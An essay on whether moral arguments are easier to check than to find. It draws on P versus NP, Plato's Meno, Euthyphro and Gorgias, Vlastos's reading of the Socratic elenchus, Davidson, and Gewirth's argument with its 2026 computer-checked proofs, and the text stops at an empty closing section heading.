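# Whether moral insights are easier to verify than to discover

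## What it means to verify a moral insight

In mathematics, an answer is often much easier to check than to find. A proof that took years to discover can take far less time to check. Moral philosophers have not settled whether the same is true of ethics. If it is, people can recognise a good moral argument that they would never have thought of themselves. Otherwise, they may be hardly better able to judge a new moral argument than to invent it.

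Suppose someone wants to find two numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to give 8,633. The obvious method is to try dividing by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), which takes 24 attempts to reach 89. Someone who already has the answer, 89 × 97, can confirm it with a single multiplication. This difference in effort grows enormously with the size of the number. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can confirm the right factors in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on that.

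Discovery, or generation, means producing a moral claim, argument or counterexample that the checker did not already have. Verification means telling correct claims or sound arguments from incorrect or unsound ones after seeing them. The generator–verifier gap is the difference between how hard it is to produce a correct answer and how hard it is to check one. Machine-learning researchers use nearly the same name, as in MLOps Community's *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), a talk about language models whose ability to check their own outputs lags behind their reasoning.

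### P versus NP

Computer scientists have defined the contrast precisely. They call a method quick if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. When n is 100, a method that needs n³ steps takes a million, which a computer finishes almost instantly. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰, which would keep the fastest supercomputers busy for tens of thousands of years.

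P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly in this sense. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a "yes", given some supporting evidence. "Does this sudoku have a solution?" belongs to NP because the evidence can be a completed grid, and the checker only has to go through its rows, columns and boxes. (Computers solve the ordinary nine-by-nine puzzle in a fraction of a second, but theorists are interested in how the work grows with the size of the grid.) Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker who can solve the problem quickly needs no evidence. The P versus NP problem is whether every problem with a quick check also has a quick solution.

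Most computer scientists expect that P does not equal NP, according to RMF24's *AI i P kontra NP. Stawką bezpieczeństwo szyfrowania na świecie*, but nobody has published an accepted proof. The problem was still open in late November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) discussed how a solution could affect encryption. A few days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof that two related classes, VP and VNP, are different. That result does not settle P versus NP, but *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes it as a central algebraic analogue of P≠NP, which theorists had regarded as a warm-up for the problem since the late 1970s.

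Even a proof that P and NP differ would show only that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly. People often conclude more broadly that checking is easier than finding and that checking is easy, without distinguishing the two claims. A proof that takes ten years to find and two years to check is easier to check than to find, but checking it is still hard. Checking also isn't always easier than finding. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

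### Wentworth's argument and the replies

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking a solution is not, in general, easier than finding one. He says people get the intuition that it is from thinking about P versus NP, but NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The intuition therefore supports only a much weaker claim, that checking is easier than finding among problems where checking is easy.

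He adds a case in which checking is harder than producing. A program halts if it eventually stops instead of running forever. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since one line that prints a word will do, but no general method can determine for every program whether it halts.

Some readers of the post pointed out that in ordinary work, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. A defender of the post answered that these cases are selected too, because people mostly delegate jobs whose results they can judge, and that reviewing looks easy only because nobody expects a reviewer to catch every mistake. The critic replied that delegation does not require catching everything, since a reasonable chance of catching a fraud is often enough.

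Others objected to the halting example. In complexity theory, verifying an answer means checking a proof of it. Someone who submits an obscure program without a proof that it halts has not provided what the checker needs, so the checker can reject it and ask for a clearer program. One commenter argued more generally that, for any yes-or-no problem, checking need never be harder than finding if we are free to choose what counts as a proof, because a checker who has a method for finding the answer can ignore the submitted proof and run that method.

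In this exchange, another commenter observed that it is easy to make a number like 8,633, which is the product of exactly two primes, because it takes one multiplication. Confirming that somebody else's large number is such a product is very hard, because the checker would have to factor it. If the maker also supplies the two primes, checking becomes easy. The difficulty of checking therefore depends a good deal on what comes with the answer, and checking a moral verdict that comes with its reasons is different from checking the verdict alone.

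Sending back whatever seems unclear is less of a safeguard against someone who means to deceive, because a deceiver looks for work that will satisfy the checker. The critics replied that people usually recognise a hidden flaw once someone points it out. One of them had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking computer code with concealed malicious behaviour, and found that lay people could quickly see most of the tricks after an explanation. But another participant noted that recognising a flaw someone has pointed out doesn't tell you whether any others remain.

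A critic can often give a counterexample to a general moral principle in one sentence, by describing a case in which the principle gives a verdict that seems false. Nothing comparably short shows that a principle has no counterexamples. People are therefore probably better at checking objections to moral principles than at checking the principles themselves. This gives some support to the idea that moral insights are easier to verify than to discover, but only for objections, and a moral inquirer would also like to check the principles.

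Wentworth seems right on the narrow point that how easy an answer is to check depends on the problem, and that nobody can infer from P versus NP how easy checking is in ethics. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he attributes to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, the stronger belief that checking is generally easy, though some readers disputed the attribution. A comment on that post describes an AI system that gives a shopper a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is the best one for her, according to her own long-term values. She cannot check the proof because she does not understand her values well enough to tell whether its assumptions about them are correct. A reply pointed out that this difficulty has nothing to do with computing effort, since nobody has stated the fridge problem precisely enough for classes such as NP to apply to it.

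Wei lists properties that make a task verifiable, and the first is agreement about what counts as a good solution. In ethics, that agreement is often missing.

### Four things to check in a moral argument

The shopper had trouble with the proof's assumptions, but she might have had none with its logic. Someone can doubt any argument's premises, the claims it starts from, without doubting the logic that leads from them to its conclusion. In Immanuel Kant's case of the murderer at the door, a murderer asks a householder where her friend is, and the friend is hiding upstairs. A short argument about this case is that every lie is wrong, and telling the murderer that the friend has left would be a lie, so telling him that would be wrong. Someone checking this argument might be checking that it is valid, that its premises are true, that its conclusion is true, or that it matters.

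An argument is valid if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion was false. Kant's argument is valid. Checking validity is the part of moral reasoning closest to mathematics. A logician with no moral views could do it, and so could a computer, once somebody had written the argument in a formal language. Long arguments in ordinary prose are harder to check because a word such as "harm" or "person" can change its meaning between steps, but the checker at least knows what to look for.

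A valid argument is sound if its premises are true. Whether telling the murderer that the friend has left would be a lie depends on the facts and the meaning of "lie". The premise that every lie is wrong is harder to check. A defender might derive it from a deeper claim, such as that a liar treats the other person as a mere tool, but then the checker has to judge that claim. Most checkers eventually rely on a moral intuition, a judgement that something is right or wrong which they do not infer from other beliefs. Multiplying 89 by 97 tests a proposed factorisation by a procedure everyone accepts. Consulting an intuition is a less independent test, because people often have conflicting intuitions about the very premise in dispute.

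The conclusion can be checked directly in the same way, and many people reject Kant's because they find it obvious that the householder may lie. They take the murderer at the door as a counterexample to the premise that every lie is wrong. Since the argument is valid, they infer from the false conclusion that at least one premise is false. Kant himself kept the premise and accepted the conclusion. Logic rules out accepting all the premises and rejecting the conclusion, but it doesn't determine whether to reject a premise or accept the conclusion.

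A true conclusion does not show that the argument for it is sound. For example, someone might argue that murder is wrong because the law forbids it and whatever the law forbids is wrong. The argument is valid and its conclusion is true, but the premise that whatever the law forbids is wrong is false, since laws have forbidden people of different races to marry. Someone who checks only the conclusion has not checked the argument, and someone who accepts the argument because its conclusion is true may reach a false one the next time she uses the premise about the law.

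An argument can also be sound and worthless. For example, it follows from the wrongness of killing a stranger for fun that doing so on a Tuesday is wrong, but this teaches us nothing. An insight has to change what a person believes, does, or notices. Mathematicians make a similar distinction. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) describes the reception of a 166-page manuscript containing an OpenAI model's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that govern fluid flow. Mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had so far learned very little from it. Judging whether an argument matters is probably even harder in ethics, because what counts as important there is itself a moral question.

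### Acceptance is not verification

Acceptance is coming to believe what one is shown, whether or not it is correct. Someone who reads a moral argument, finds it convincing and changes her mind has accepted it, but she has verified it only if she would have rejected a bad argument.

Take an invented case. A checker reads 1,000 moral arguments, of which 100 are sound and 900 are not. She accepts 70% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones. That makes 70 sound arguments and 540 unsound ones, 610 in all, and the share of accepted arguments that are sound is 70/610, or about 11%. In terms of proportions, the calculation is

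0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.07 / 0.61 ≈ 0.11.

An argument picked at random had a 10% chance of being sound before she read it, and her approval raises that chance by little more than one percentage point. Yet an experiment that used only sound arguments would have shown that she recognised seven out of ten, which would have made her seem very good at verification.

The problem is that she accepts too many unsound arguments. If she accepted only 5% of them, and still accepted 70% of the sound ones, she would accept 45 unsound arguments and 70 sound ones, so about 61% of the arguments she accepted would be sound. The proportion of sound arguments in the pile also matters. If half were sound and she kept her original two acceptance rates, about 54% of the arguments she accepted would be sound, but her judgement would contribute very little to that figure, since accepting arguments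 at random would give about 50%.

Even if three people with the original rates independently judged each of the 1,000 arguments and kept only those they all accepted, only about 15% of the remaining arguments would be sound. In ethics, their judgments probably wouldn't be independent either, because people who grew up in the same society tend to share intuitions and so make the same mistakes. Nearly everyone could find a moral argument convincing because they share the same blind spot.

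To estimate the two rates, an experimenter would need a set of arguments already known to be sound or unsound. In ethics, the experimenter can test whether people recognize invalid arguments by including deliberate logical errors. Testing whether they recognize false premises would require an uncontroversial list of true and false moral premises, which no one has.

### What there would be to verify

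The contents of such a key would depend on what makes a moral claim true. Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. For a realist, the householder's lie is either wrong or not, and a checker verifies the claim if her judgement responds to that fact. Everyone might accept the claim and still be mistaken. The realist therefore needs to explain why human intuitions would track the moral facts at all. Without an explanation, it is hard to say how often the checker is right.

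Other philosophers think that moral truth depends on people's attitudes. On a very simple version, an act is wrong for a person if she disapproves of it, so sincerely accepting a moral claim comes close to verifying it, since there is little left for her to be wrong about. Few accept this version. On a more plausible one, an act is wrong for her if she would disapprove of it after learning the relevant facts, reasoning without error and thinking the matter through. Her present acceptance is then evidence about where such reflection would lead, and poor evidence if she is tired, ill-informed or swayed by a good speaker. The shopper with her fridge had this problem, since she could not check the proof even though the facts in question were about her own values. Making morality depend on attitudes changes what a checker has to find out, but may not make it much easier to find out.

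Both views therefore allow that a person can accept a moral argument they shouldn't. This matters in practice now that AI systems produce arguments people had failed to find. Both proofs that VP and VNP differ came with versions written for Lean, software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that Anthropic's proof passed checks by three independently built programs, while no thorough independent review by human mathematicians was yet on public record. Mathematicians can thus have strong grounds for believing a result that none of them could have produced and few of them yet understand.

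An AI system might offer its users a moral argument they could not have found themselves. Software could confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but the users would still have to judge whether the premises are true. Some proposals for training AI systems rely on people being able to make such judgments. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike states the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. His example is a person who could not find a bug in a large program but can tell whether a bug that a second model points out is real. That person can run the program to check, whereas users have to judge a moral premise themselves. If users accept 70% of sound moral arguments and 60% of unsound ones, training on their approval will be almost as likely to reward an unsound argument as a sound one.

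## Socrates, the geometry lesson and the argument with Callicles

In his dialogue *Meno*, written in the fourth century BC, Plato raises the problem of how anyone could recognise a correct answer about virtue. The Athenian philosopher Socrates (469–399 BC) asks a young aristocrat named Meno what virtue is, and finds fault with each definition Meno offers until Meno has none left. When Socrates proposes that they search for the answer together, Meno asks how Socrates would recognise the right answer if he found it, since he doesn't already know what it is.

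Socrates turns the question into a dilemma, which philosophers call Meno's paradox. Nobody can search for what he knows, because he already has it, or for what he does not know, because he does not know what to look for. The dilemma leaves out the ordinary case in which someone knows enough about a thing to recognise it but has not found it yet. *Meno's Paradox in Context* (Ebrey 2014) gives the example of lost keys, which their owner can recognise because she knows what they are like. Similarly, a geometer looking for a proof knows which result she wants to prove and how geometric proofs work. But someone who knows only that she is looking for her nephew's favourite thing to play with could pick it up and put it down again without realising she had found it.

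Ebrey argues that a person looking for a definition of virtue has the same problem as the person looking for the nephew's toy. Socrates wants the definition to identify the one thing that makes every virtue a virtue. He also holds that nobody can know anything else about virtue, such as whether it can be taught, before knowing what it is. The searchers therefore know nothing about virtue that they could use to check a proposed definition, in the way that multiplying the factors checks a proposed factorisation.

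### The geometry lesson

Socrates answers Meno with a demonstration. In Plato's account (*Plato in Twelve Volumes*, trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates asks Meno to call over an attendant, and Meno picks an enslaved boy who was born in his household and has never studied geometry. Socrates draws a square in the sand with sides of 2 feet, and the boy works out that its area is 2 × 2 = 4 square feet. Socrates then asks how long the sides of a square with twice that area, 8 square feet, would be.

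The boy says that the side is clearly double, or 4 feet. Socrates draws a square with sides of 4 feet, and the boy sees that it contains four squares of the original size, so its area is 16, not 8. Since 8 is between 4 and 16, the side must be between 2 and 4 feet, so he tries 3. But 3 × 3 = 9, and the boy admits that he does not know. Meno had complained that Socrates numbed him like a torpedo fish, which stuns its prey with an electric shock. Socrates replies that the shock has done the boy good, because until then he would have told any audience that doubling the side doubles the area.

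Socrates then puts four of the original squares together to make a large square with an area of 16. He draws a diagonal across each of the four, so that the diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal leaves half of its square, with an area of 2, inside the tilted square, which therefore has an area of 4 × 2 = 8. The boy agrees that the side of the square he was looking for is the diagonal of the original square.

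The boy could not have found the diagonal by guessing lengths, because it is √8 feet long, or about 2.83, and no fraction multiplied by itself gives exactly 8 (2.8 gives 7.84, and 2.83 gives 8.0089). Socrates had told him that he could point to the line if he would rather not work out a number. Checking the diagonal takes only a drawing and some counting, so the answer here is much easier to verify than to find.

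Socrates supplied the answer when he drew the diagonals and asked the boy how big the resulting square was, though he insists that he taught him nothing and only asked questions. The lesson is therefore poor evidence that the boy could discover geometry for himself, but better evidence that he could check a result he had not discovered. Admittedly, the boy says yes to nearly everything Socrates asks, and he might also have said yes to a false proof. But he could test answers without relying on Socrates by counting squares, and this made him reject two of his own answers, including one that had seemed obvious to him. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the count, and can fold a square of paper to confirm that the diagonal halves it.

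### Recollection and the dreamlike opinions

Socrates explains the boy's success by the doctrine of recollection. He says that the soul is immortal and learned everything before this life, so what people call learning is really remembering. If the doctrine is true, it answers Meno, because someone who finds the truth can recognise it much as she might recognise a face she had forgotten. Socrates says he heard the doctrine from priests and priestesses, and he later declines to vouch for all its details. He is more confident that people who think they should look for what they do not know are better and braver than people who think looking is useless.

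Even if the doctrine is true, a feeling of recognition is a weak check. The boy was just as confident when he wrongly said that doubling the side would double the area. Some other test has to distinguish real recollection from a mistake that feels the same, and in the lesson that test was counting.

Socrates says that the boy's new opinions are like a dream, and that he will have exact knowledge only after someone has asked him the same questions many times and in many ways. Near the end of the dialogue, he compares true opinions to the statues of the legendary craftsman Daedalus, which were said to run away unless tied down. We tie an opinion down by working out why it is true, and Socrates says that this is what he meant by recollection. On this account, a person can be right, and can even have followed a good argument, without having knowledge. Someone who finds a moral argument convincing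 while she reads it, but can't say a week later why it convinced her, is in much the same state as the boy.

### What could take the place of counting

In another dialogue, the *Euthyphro*, Socrates explains why moral disputes are harder to settle. He meets Euthyphro, who is on his way to prosecute his own father for murder. A hired labourer had killed one of the family's slaves, and Euthyphro's father tied the labourer up and left him in a ditch, where he died. Euthyphro's relatives think it impious for a son to prosecute his father, but Euthyphro thinks it pious and says he knows exactly what piety is.

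Socrates points out to Euthyphro that the two of them would soon settle a disagreement about numbers by calculating, about length by measuring, or about weight by using scales. The disagreements that make people enemies are about what is just and unjust, noble and shameful, good and bad. Socrates uses this contrast to attack Euthyphro's suggestion that the pious is whatever the gods love. The gods quarrel over the same questions, so some of them would love an act that others hated, and the act would be both pious and impious. His point is that people who disagree about justice have no comparable way to settle the question, though he does not conclude that there is no truth about it.

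Sometimes a verdict about a particular case tests a moral claim nearly as well. In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus, an old man, seems to think that justice means telling the truth and returning what one has borrowed. Socrates asks about a friend who lends someone his weapons, goes mad and then asks for them back. Cephalus agrees at once that it would be wrong to return them. His account of justice fails almost as quickly as the boy's guess of 3 feet, because nobody in the room doubts the verdict.

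The same method would not help Euthyphro's family. They could use the case of the dead labourer to test the principle that a son should never prosecute his father, but they disagree about what Euthyphro should do in that case. Counting settled the boy's question because he trusted the procedure before he knew what answer it would give. Judgments about cases can settle a moral question when everyone shares them, but in many of the most important disputes people judge the cases differently.

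### The elenchus

Socrates usually tests a claim against the other person's own beliefs, using a method called the elenchus (from the Greek for "refutation"). *Socratic Philosophizing* (2020), a survey of the scholarship, reports Gregory Vlastos's description of the method from an influential 1983 article. Someone asserts a claim, p. Socrates gets him to agree to further premises, such as q and r, and shows him that these entail that p is false. Socrates then treats p as refuted.

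The survey illustrates this with the young Charmides, who claims that sound-mindedness is restraint. Socrates gets him to agree that sound-mindedness is always a fine thing and that restraint is not always a fine thing. If both admissions are true, sound-mindedness cannot be restraint. In symbols, the argument is

q, r ⊢ not-p,

where ⊢ means that what follows it can be deduced from what comes before. This shows only that p, q and r cannot all be true. Charmides could avoid the contradiction by giving up p, but he could also do so by deciding that restraint is always fine after all, or that sound-mindedness sometimes isn't.

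Vlastos called this the problem of the elenchus. Socrates says he has proved a claim false, when he has shown only that it conflicts with premises he gave no argument for. He seems to notice the difficulty in a passage of the *Protagoras* that Potter (1993) quotes in *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth*. Protagoras has agreed that each thing has only one opposite and that wisdom is distinct from temperance. Socrates shows that these claims conflict and asks which one they should give up. He then gives up the second without explaining why he keeps the first. Readers who reject Kant's conclusion about the murderer at the door face the same sort of choice, as do philosophers who have proved that attractive principles about population size are inconsistent with one another.

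### Callicles

In Plato's *Gorgias* (1925), Socrates argues with Callicles, an ambitious young Athenian who thinks conventional justice is a device the weak use to restrain the strong. Callicles says the best life is one of letting one's desires grow as large as possible and satisfying them. Socrates asks him whether pleasure and the good are the same thing. Callicles says they are, but adds that he says so to avoid contradicting his earlier statements.

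Socrates gives two arguments against Callicles' view that pleasure is the good. First, he argues that good and bad are opposites, like health and sickness, so nobody can have both at once in the same respect. But a thirsty man who is drinking feels the pain of thirst and the pleasure of drinking together, and the two stop together. So pleasure cannot be the good. The second argument starts from Callicles' belief that brave men are good and cowards are bad. Callicles admits that when the enemy retreats, cowards are at least as pleased as the brave. If pleasure and the good were the same, cowards would be at least as good as brave men. Callicles replies that he has always thought some pleasures better than others.

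By saying this, Callicles gives up the claim that pleasure and the good are the same, but he probably never believed it. His sincerity matters a great deal to Socrates. Davidson, in *Plato's Philosopher*, quotes Socrates' plea to Callicles not to "answer whatever comes into your head, contrary to your real opinion". The plea is logically puzzling, because whether statements are inconsistent doesn't depend on whether anybody believes them. Vlastos explained it by saying that Socrates wants to find out both how people should live and whether the person answering him lives that way. If Callicles answers insincerely, Socrates may still refute a statement without having examined Callicles.

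Callicles eventually refuses to go on, and for a while Socrates has to answer his own questions. Later Callicles says that Socrates somehow seems right to him but that, like most people, he is not quite persuaded. Socrates answers that Callicles resists him out of love for the Athenian people, and will be persuaded if they go over the same questions again, and better. Socrates had the same hope for the boy in the *Meno*, that more questioning would turn his dreamlike opinions into knowledge.

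Unlike the boy, who agreed with the conclusion but needed a firmer grasp of the reasons, Callicles could not fault the reasons and still did not believe the conclusion. People can accept an argument they haven't verified, and Callicles may have done the reverse by checking every step without being convinced. He may also have been right to hold back, if one of the premises he had agreed to was false.

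### Vlastos's solution

Vlastos proposed that Socrates relies on an assumption, which Vlastos labelled A, that anyone with a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its falsehood. On this assumption, if Charmides had saved his definition by taking back one of his admissions, Socrates could have found other beliefs Charmides held that led to the same result. The two arguments against Callicles are an example, since someone who rejected everything Socrates said about cowards would still have to answer the argument about the thirsty man.

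Vlastos found his main evidence for A in the *Gorgias*. Socrates tells Callicles that unless he disproves the view that doing wrong and escaping punishment is the worst of evils, he will disagree with himself for the rest of his life. Callicles thinks the view is absurd, so Socrates must believe that Callicles already holds it in some way, or holds other beliefs that commit him to it.

A second assumption, B, is that Socrates' own moral beliefs are consistent. From A and B, Vlastos derived C, that all of Socrates' moral beliefs are true. If one of them were false, then by A he would also have true beliefs that contradicted it, which B rules out. So whenever Socrates agrees with the premises of a refutation, those premises must be true, and the claim that conflicts with them must be false. According to Vlastos, Socrates never argued for A or B but relied on his experience that the people he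 questioned kept contradicting themselves and he did not.

If A were true, consistency would be as good a test in ethics as counting is in geometry. Anyone who removed every contradiction from her beliefs would have no false moral beliefs left. She would not need to know the truth in advance, which would answer Meno without the doctrine that the soul learned everything before birth.

### Objections to the solution

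*Socratic Philosophizing* describes the later debate. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith objected that experience could not have supported A. Each of Socrates' conversations showed him only that someone's beliefs conflicted, not which were true. He could not have observed that people with false moral beliefs also had true ones that contradicted them, unless he could already tell the true from the false. Richard Kraut added that Socrates had only so many arguments, so it would be arrogant of him to think he could find another whenever someone took back a premise.

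Brickhouse and Smith also found a gap in the derivation of C. Under A, the true beliefs that contradict a false moral belief need not be moral beliefs themselves. Suppose a doctor believes that she ought to give a patient a certain drug and that she ought never to poison anyone. These beliefs conflict only if she also believes the drug is poisonous, which is a belief about chemistry. So one of her moral beliefs could be false even though her moral beliefs were all consistent with each other. Vlastos could close the gap by assuming that all of Socrates' relevant beliefs are consistent, including the factual ones, but Brickhouse and Smith saw no reason to think Socrates had examined his factual beliefs so carefully.

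Potter raises a simpler difficulty. Suppose someone falsely believes that she may break a promise whenever keeping it is inconvenient, and her only conflicting belief is that promises bind her. If she notices the conflict and discards the second belief, her beliefs become consistent, but she is worse off. For A to hold, she must either have other true beliefs that would reveal the mistake or be unable to discard this one. Potter concludes that A requires people to have some true beliefs they cannot discard. It is not obvious why they would, since people do sometimes talk themselves out of a scruple.

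Kraut thought that Socrates did not need A. Every argument starts from premises it does not argue for, and people don't usually say this stops it from being a proof. Socrates used premises that seemed clearly true, such as that doing well and doing badly are opposites. In his reply, Vlastos conceded that there was no evidence for A outside the *Gorgias*. He now said that in the earlier dialogues Socrates argues much as other philosophers do, choosing premises so reasonable and well entrenched that he sees little risk of anyone giving them up to save a claim.

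I think Kraut is right about the logic, but his answer makes the elenchus an ordinary argument whose premises the checker has to judge for herself. Santana later suggested that the premises have more support than the claim they refute, because Socrates and the other person both accept the premises, while only one accepts the claim. Their agreement is some evidence, though not much if they share blind spots.

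Hugh Benson drew a more modest conclusion, that an elenchus can show only that a person's beliefs conflict. Knowing what courage is requires consistent beliefs about it, so someone who contradicts himself about courage does not know what it is. Socrates can establish this even if neither of them has the right definition. Of the things scholars have claimed for the elenchus, this seems to me the one that Socrates can verify. Learning that he lacks knowledge is useful to someone like Euthyphro, who is relying on that knowledge in prosecuting his father, but it doesn't show whether he should stop.

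### Davidson and the truth in everyone

The American philosopher Donald Davidson took up Vlastos's idea in 1985. He wrote that some of our beliefs are almost certainly false, so making them consistent may as easily reduce our knowledge as increase it. We also cannot simply look for truths that are independent of our beliefs, because we have only our own standards for recognising them, which is the problem Meno raised.

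Davidson nevertheless thought that Plato came back to the elenchus late in life, and that he was right to. Gjesdal (2014), in *Davidson and Gadamer on Plato's Dialectical Ethics*, quotes Davidson's view that the method depends on there being "enough truth in everyone" to give us hope of learning what the good life is. Davidson had his own reason for believing this, from his work on interpretation. He argued that we can understand what other people say only if we take most of their beliefs to be true. If a stranger seemed to be wrong about almost everything, we should conclude that we had mistranslated her. If most of anyone's beliefs must be true, a false belief will tend to clash with the true ones around it, so removing contradictions will usually remove errors.

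This is a better defence of the elenchus than Socrates' own experience could provide, but it supports a weaker claim than A, because a person can be right about most things and still be wrong about justice. Davidson's argument also seems stronger for beliefs about tables and weather than for moral beliefs, since we can understand what a stranger means by "unjust" while disagreeing with her about many of the things she calls unjust.

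The geometry lesson contains a hard case for A, the assumption that anyone with a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its negation. Meno owned the boy and watched him follow a proof. If A is true, and Meno believed he was entitled to own the boy, then Meno also had true beliefs from which it followed that he was not. He may have had such beliefs, but neither he nor Socrates mentions any, and Socrates treats the boy's enslavement as unremarkable even though he had spent years testing his own beliefs in conversation. If their beliefs about slavery were contradictory, neither man noticed, so the contradiction did not correct them.

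### In defence of the people Socrates questioned

Unlike all these writers, Beversluis (2000), in *Cross-Examining Socrates*, doubts that Socrates' refutations reveal real contradictions. Socrates, he says, draws people into discussion without warning them that he means to refute them. Socrates then asks them to agree to statements that look harmless or even trivially true, and later holds them to each admission. Beversluis argues that Socrates often steers people into positions they did not hold when the conversation began, although the refutation seems to come from their own beliefs.

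Beversluis also argues that many of the steps in Socrates' arguments are fallacious, according to *Cross-Examining Socrates* (2001), a review of his book in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review. With Protagoras, for example, Socrates assumes that whatever is not just must be unjust, though many things are neither. With Ion, who recites Homer for a living and calls him the best of poets, Socrates takes "best" to mean "most knowledgeable". Beversluis thinks Plato overrated these arguments. The reviewer objects that Plato may have given Socrates bad arguments on purpose, to show what was wrong with the method.

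Another reason for caution is Davidson's observation, reported by Gjesdal, that in the early dialogues the other person always turns out to have inconsistent opinions, and Socrates never does. Davidson also found no real case in them of Socrates learning from the discussion. Socrates chooses the questions, so the beliefs he tests are mostly other people's. Ronald Polansky had argued against Vlastos that if Socrates already believes all the premises, a refutation looks more like a way of passing on his views than a way of discovering anything.

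According to Beversluis, Callicles is the only person in these dialogues whom Socrates does not claim to have refuted. Callicles' reluctance may be more reasonable than Socrates allows. Suppose that an argument needs ten premises, and that Callicles is 95% sure of each. If the premises are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. He could agree to each premise when Socrates asks, find no mistake in the logic, and still have considerable doubt that the argument is sound. If he also began with strong reasons to think the conclusion false, he could reasonably suspect that one of the premises was wrong, even if he could not say which.

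## A proof of a moral principle, checked by computer

Callicles had to judge the logic of Socrates' arguments while losing to them in front of an audience. A philosopher today can have a computer check the logic. In 2018 two researchers in Berlin did this with an argument whose conclusion is a moral principle, and the argument passed.

### What a proof assistant guarantees

The user of a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, types in definitions and axioms (statements the proof may use without proving them), then the theorem, then the steps that lead to it. A small core program checks each step against a fixed list of inference rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks one. Other programs can search for missing steps, but the core checks whatever they find.

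Kant's argument about the murderer at the door would take only a few lines:

∀x (Lie(x) → Wrong(x)), Lie(a) ⊢ Wrong(a).

The first axiom is that every lie is wrong, and the second is that the act a, telling the murderer that the friend has left, is a lie. A proof assistant would accept at once the proof that a is wrong. It would also accept the proof with "admirable" in place of "wrong", because it treats both words as labels. This check shows that the theorem follows from the axioms, but it is no evidence that the axioms are true.

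Mathematicians mostly agree about their axioms, so this guarantee is very valuable to them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that many of the proofs came with Lean versions. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version might contain errors. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a day later the company withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others. The error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others that depended on it.

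In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but worried about the proofs Lean had not checked.

Checking by computer can also be fairly quick. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said its model spent about 88 hours on its Navier–Stokes solution and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. The article points out that mathematicians still have to assess the assumptions and significance of a formally verified result. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the 722 manuscripts in his field and thought only seven were relevant.

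Lean users type "sorry" wherever they have not yet proved a step. Quartz (2026) reported that when OpenAI released ten earlier results in August, their Lean proofs contained no "sorry". A moral argument can also have every step proved.

### Gewirth's argument

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth (1912–2004) tried to show that anyone who acts must grant certain rights to everyone else who acts, or else contradict herself. His conclusion, the Principle of Generic Consistency, requires each of us to respect other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as our own. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth*, freedom here means controlling one's behaviour by one's own unforced choice. Well-being includes life, health and whatever else people generally need to act successfully, such as education and not being a victim of theft.

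The legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld, who has spent much of his career defending the argument, set it out in numbered steps in a book of 1991. The computer version uses six of them. Beyleveld calls his imaginary agent Agnes, and she reasons as follows:

(1) I act voluntarily for some purpose E, so I am an agent.

(2) E is good, in the sense that I value it.

(3) I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.

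(4) So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.

(5) So I have a right to my freedom and well-being.

(13) So every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

"Good" in step (2) means only that the person acting thinks the action is worth doing. Even a burglar thinks this about breaking into a house, or he wouldn't do it. Step (3) also applies to him, since he needs his life, his health and control of his own movements as much as a mountaineer or a chess player does.

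The right in step (5) is a claim right, which puts duties on other people. If Agnes has it, others ought not to interfere with her freedom and well-being. Gewirth argues that she cannot deny this, because she would then be accepting that others may leave her without things she regards as indispensable.

The move from (5) to (13) depends on why Agnes has to claim the right. Suppose she claimed it because she was clever. She would have to admit that she would lose it if she became less clever. But by the earlier steps, she must claim it as long as she acts for purposes, clever or not. Being an agent must therefore be enough to have the right, so Brian, who is also an agent, has it too.

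The encyclopedia notes that this shows only that every rational agent must *hold* that all agents have rights. That would still be a remarkable result. Vlastos's assumption implies that Meno had beliefs that counted against owning the boy, and this result would supply them. Meno acted for purposes and needed his freedom to do so, which would have committed him to thinking that the boy had a right to freedom too.

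### What the software confirmed

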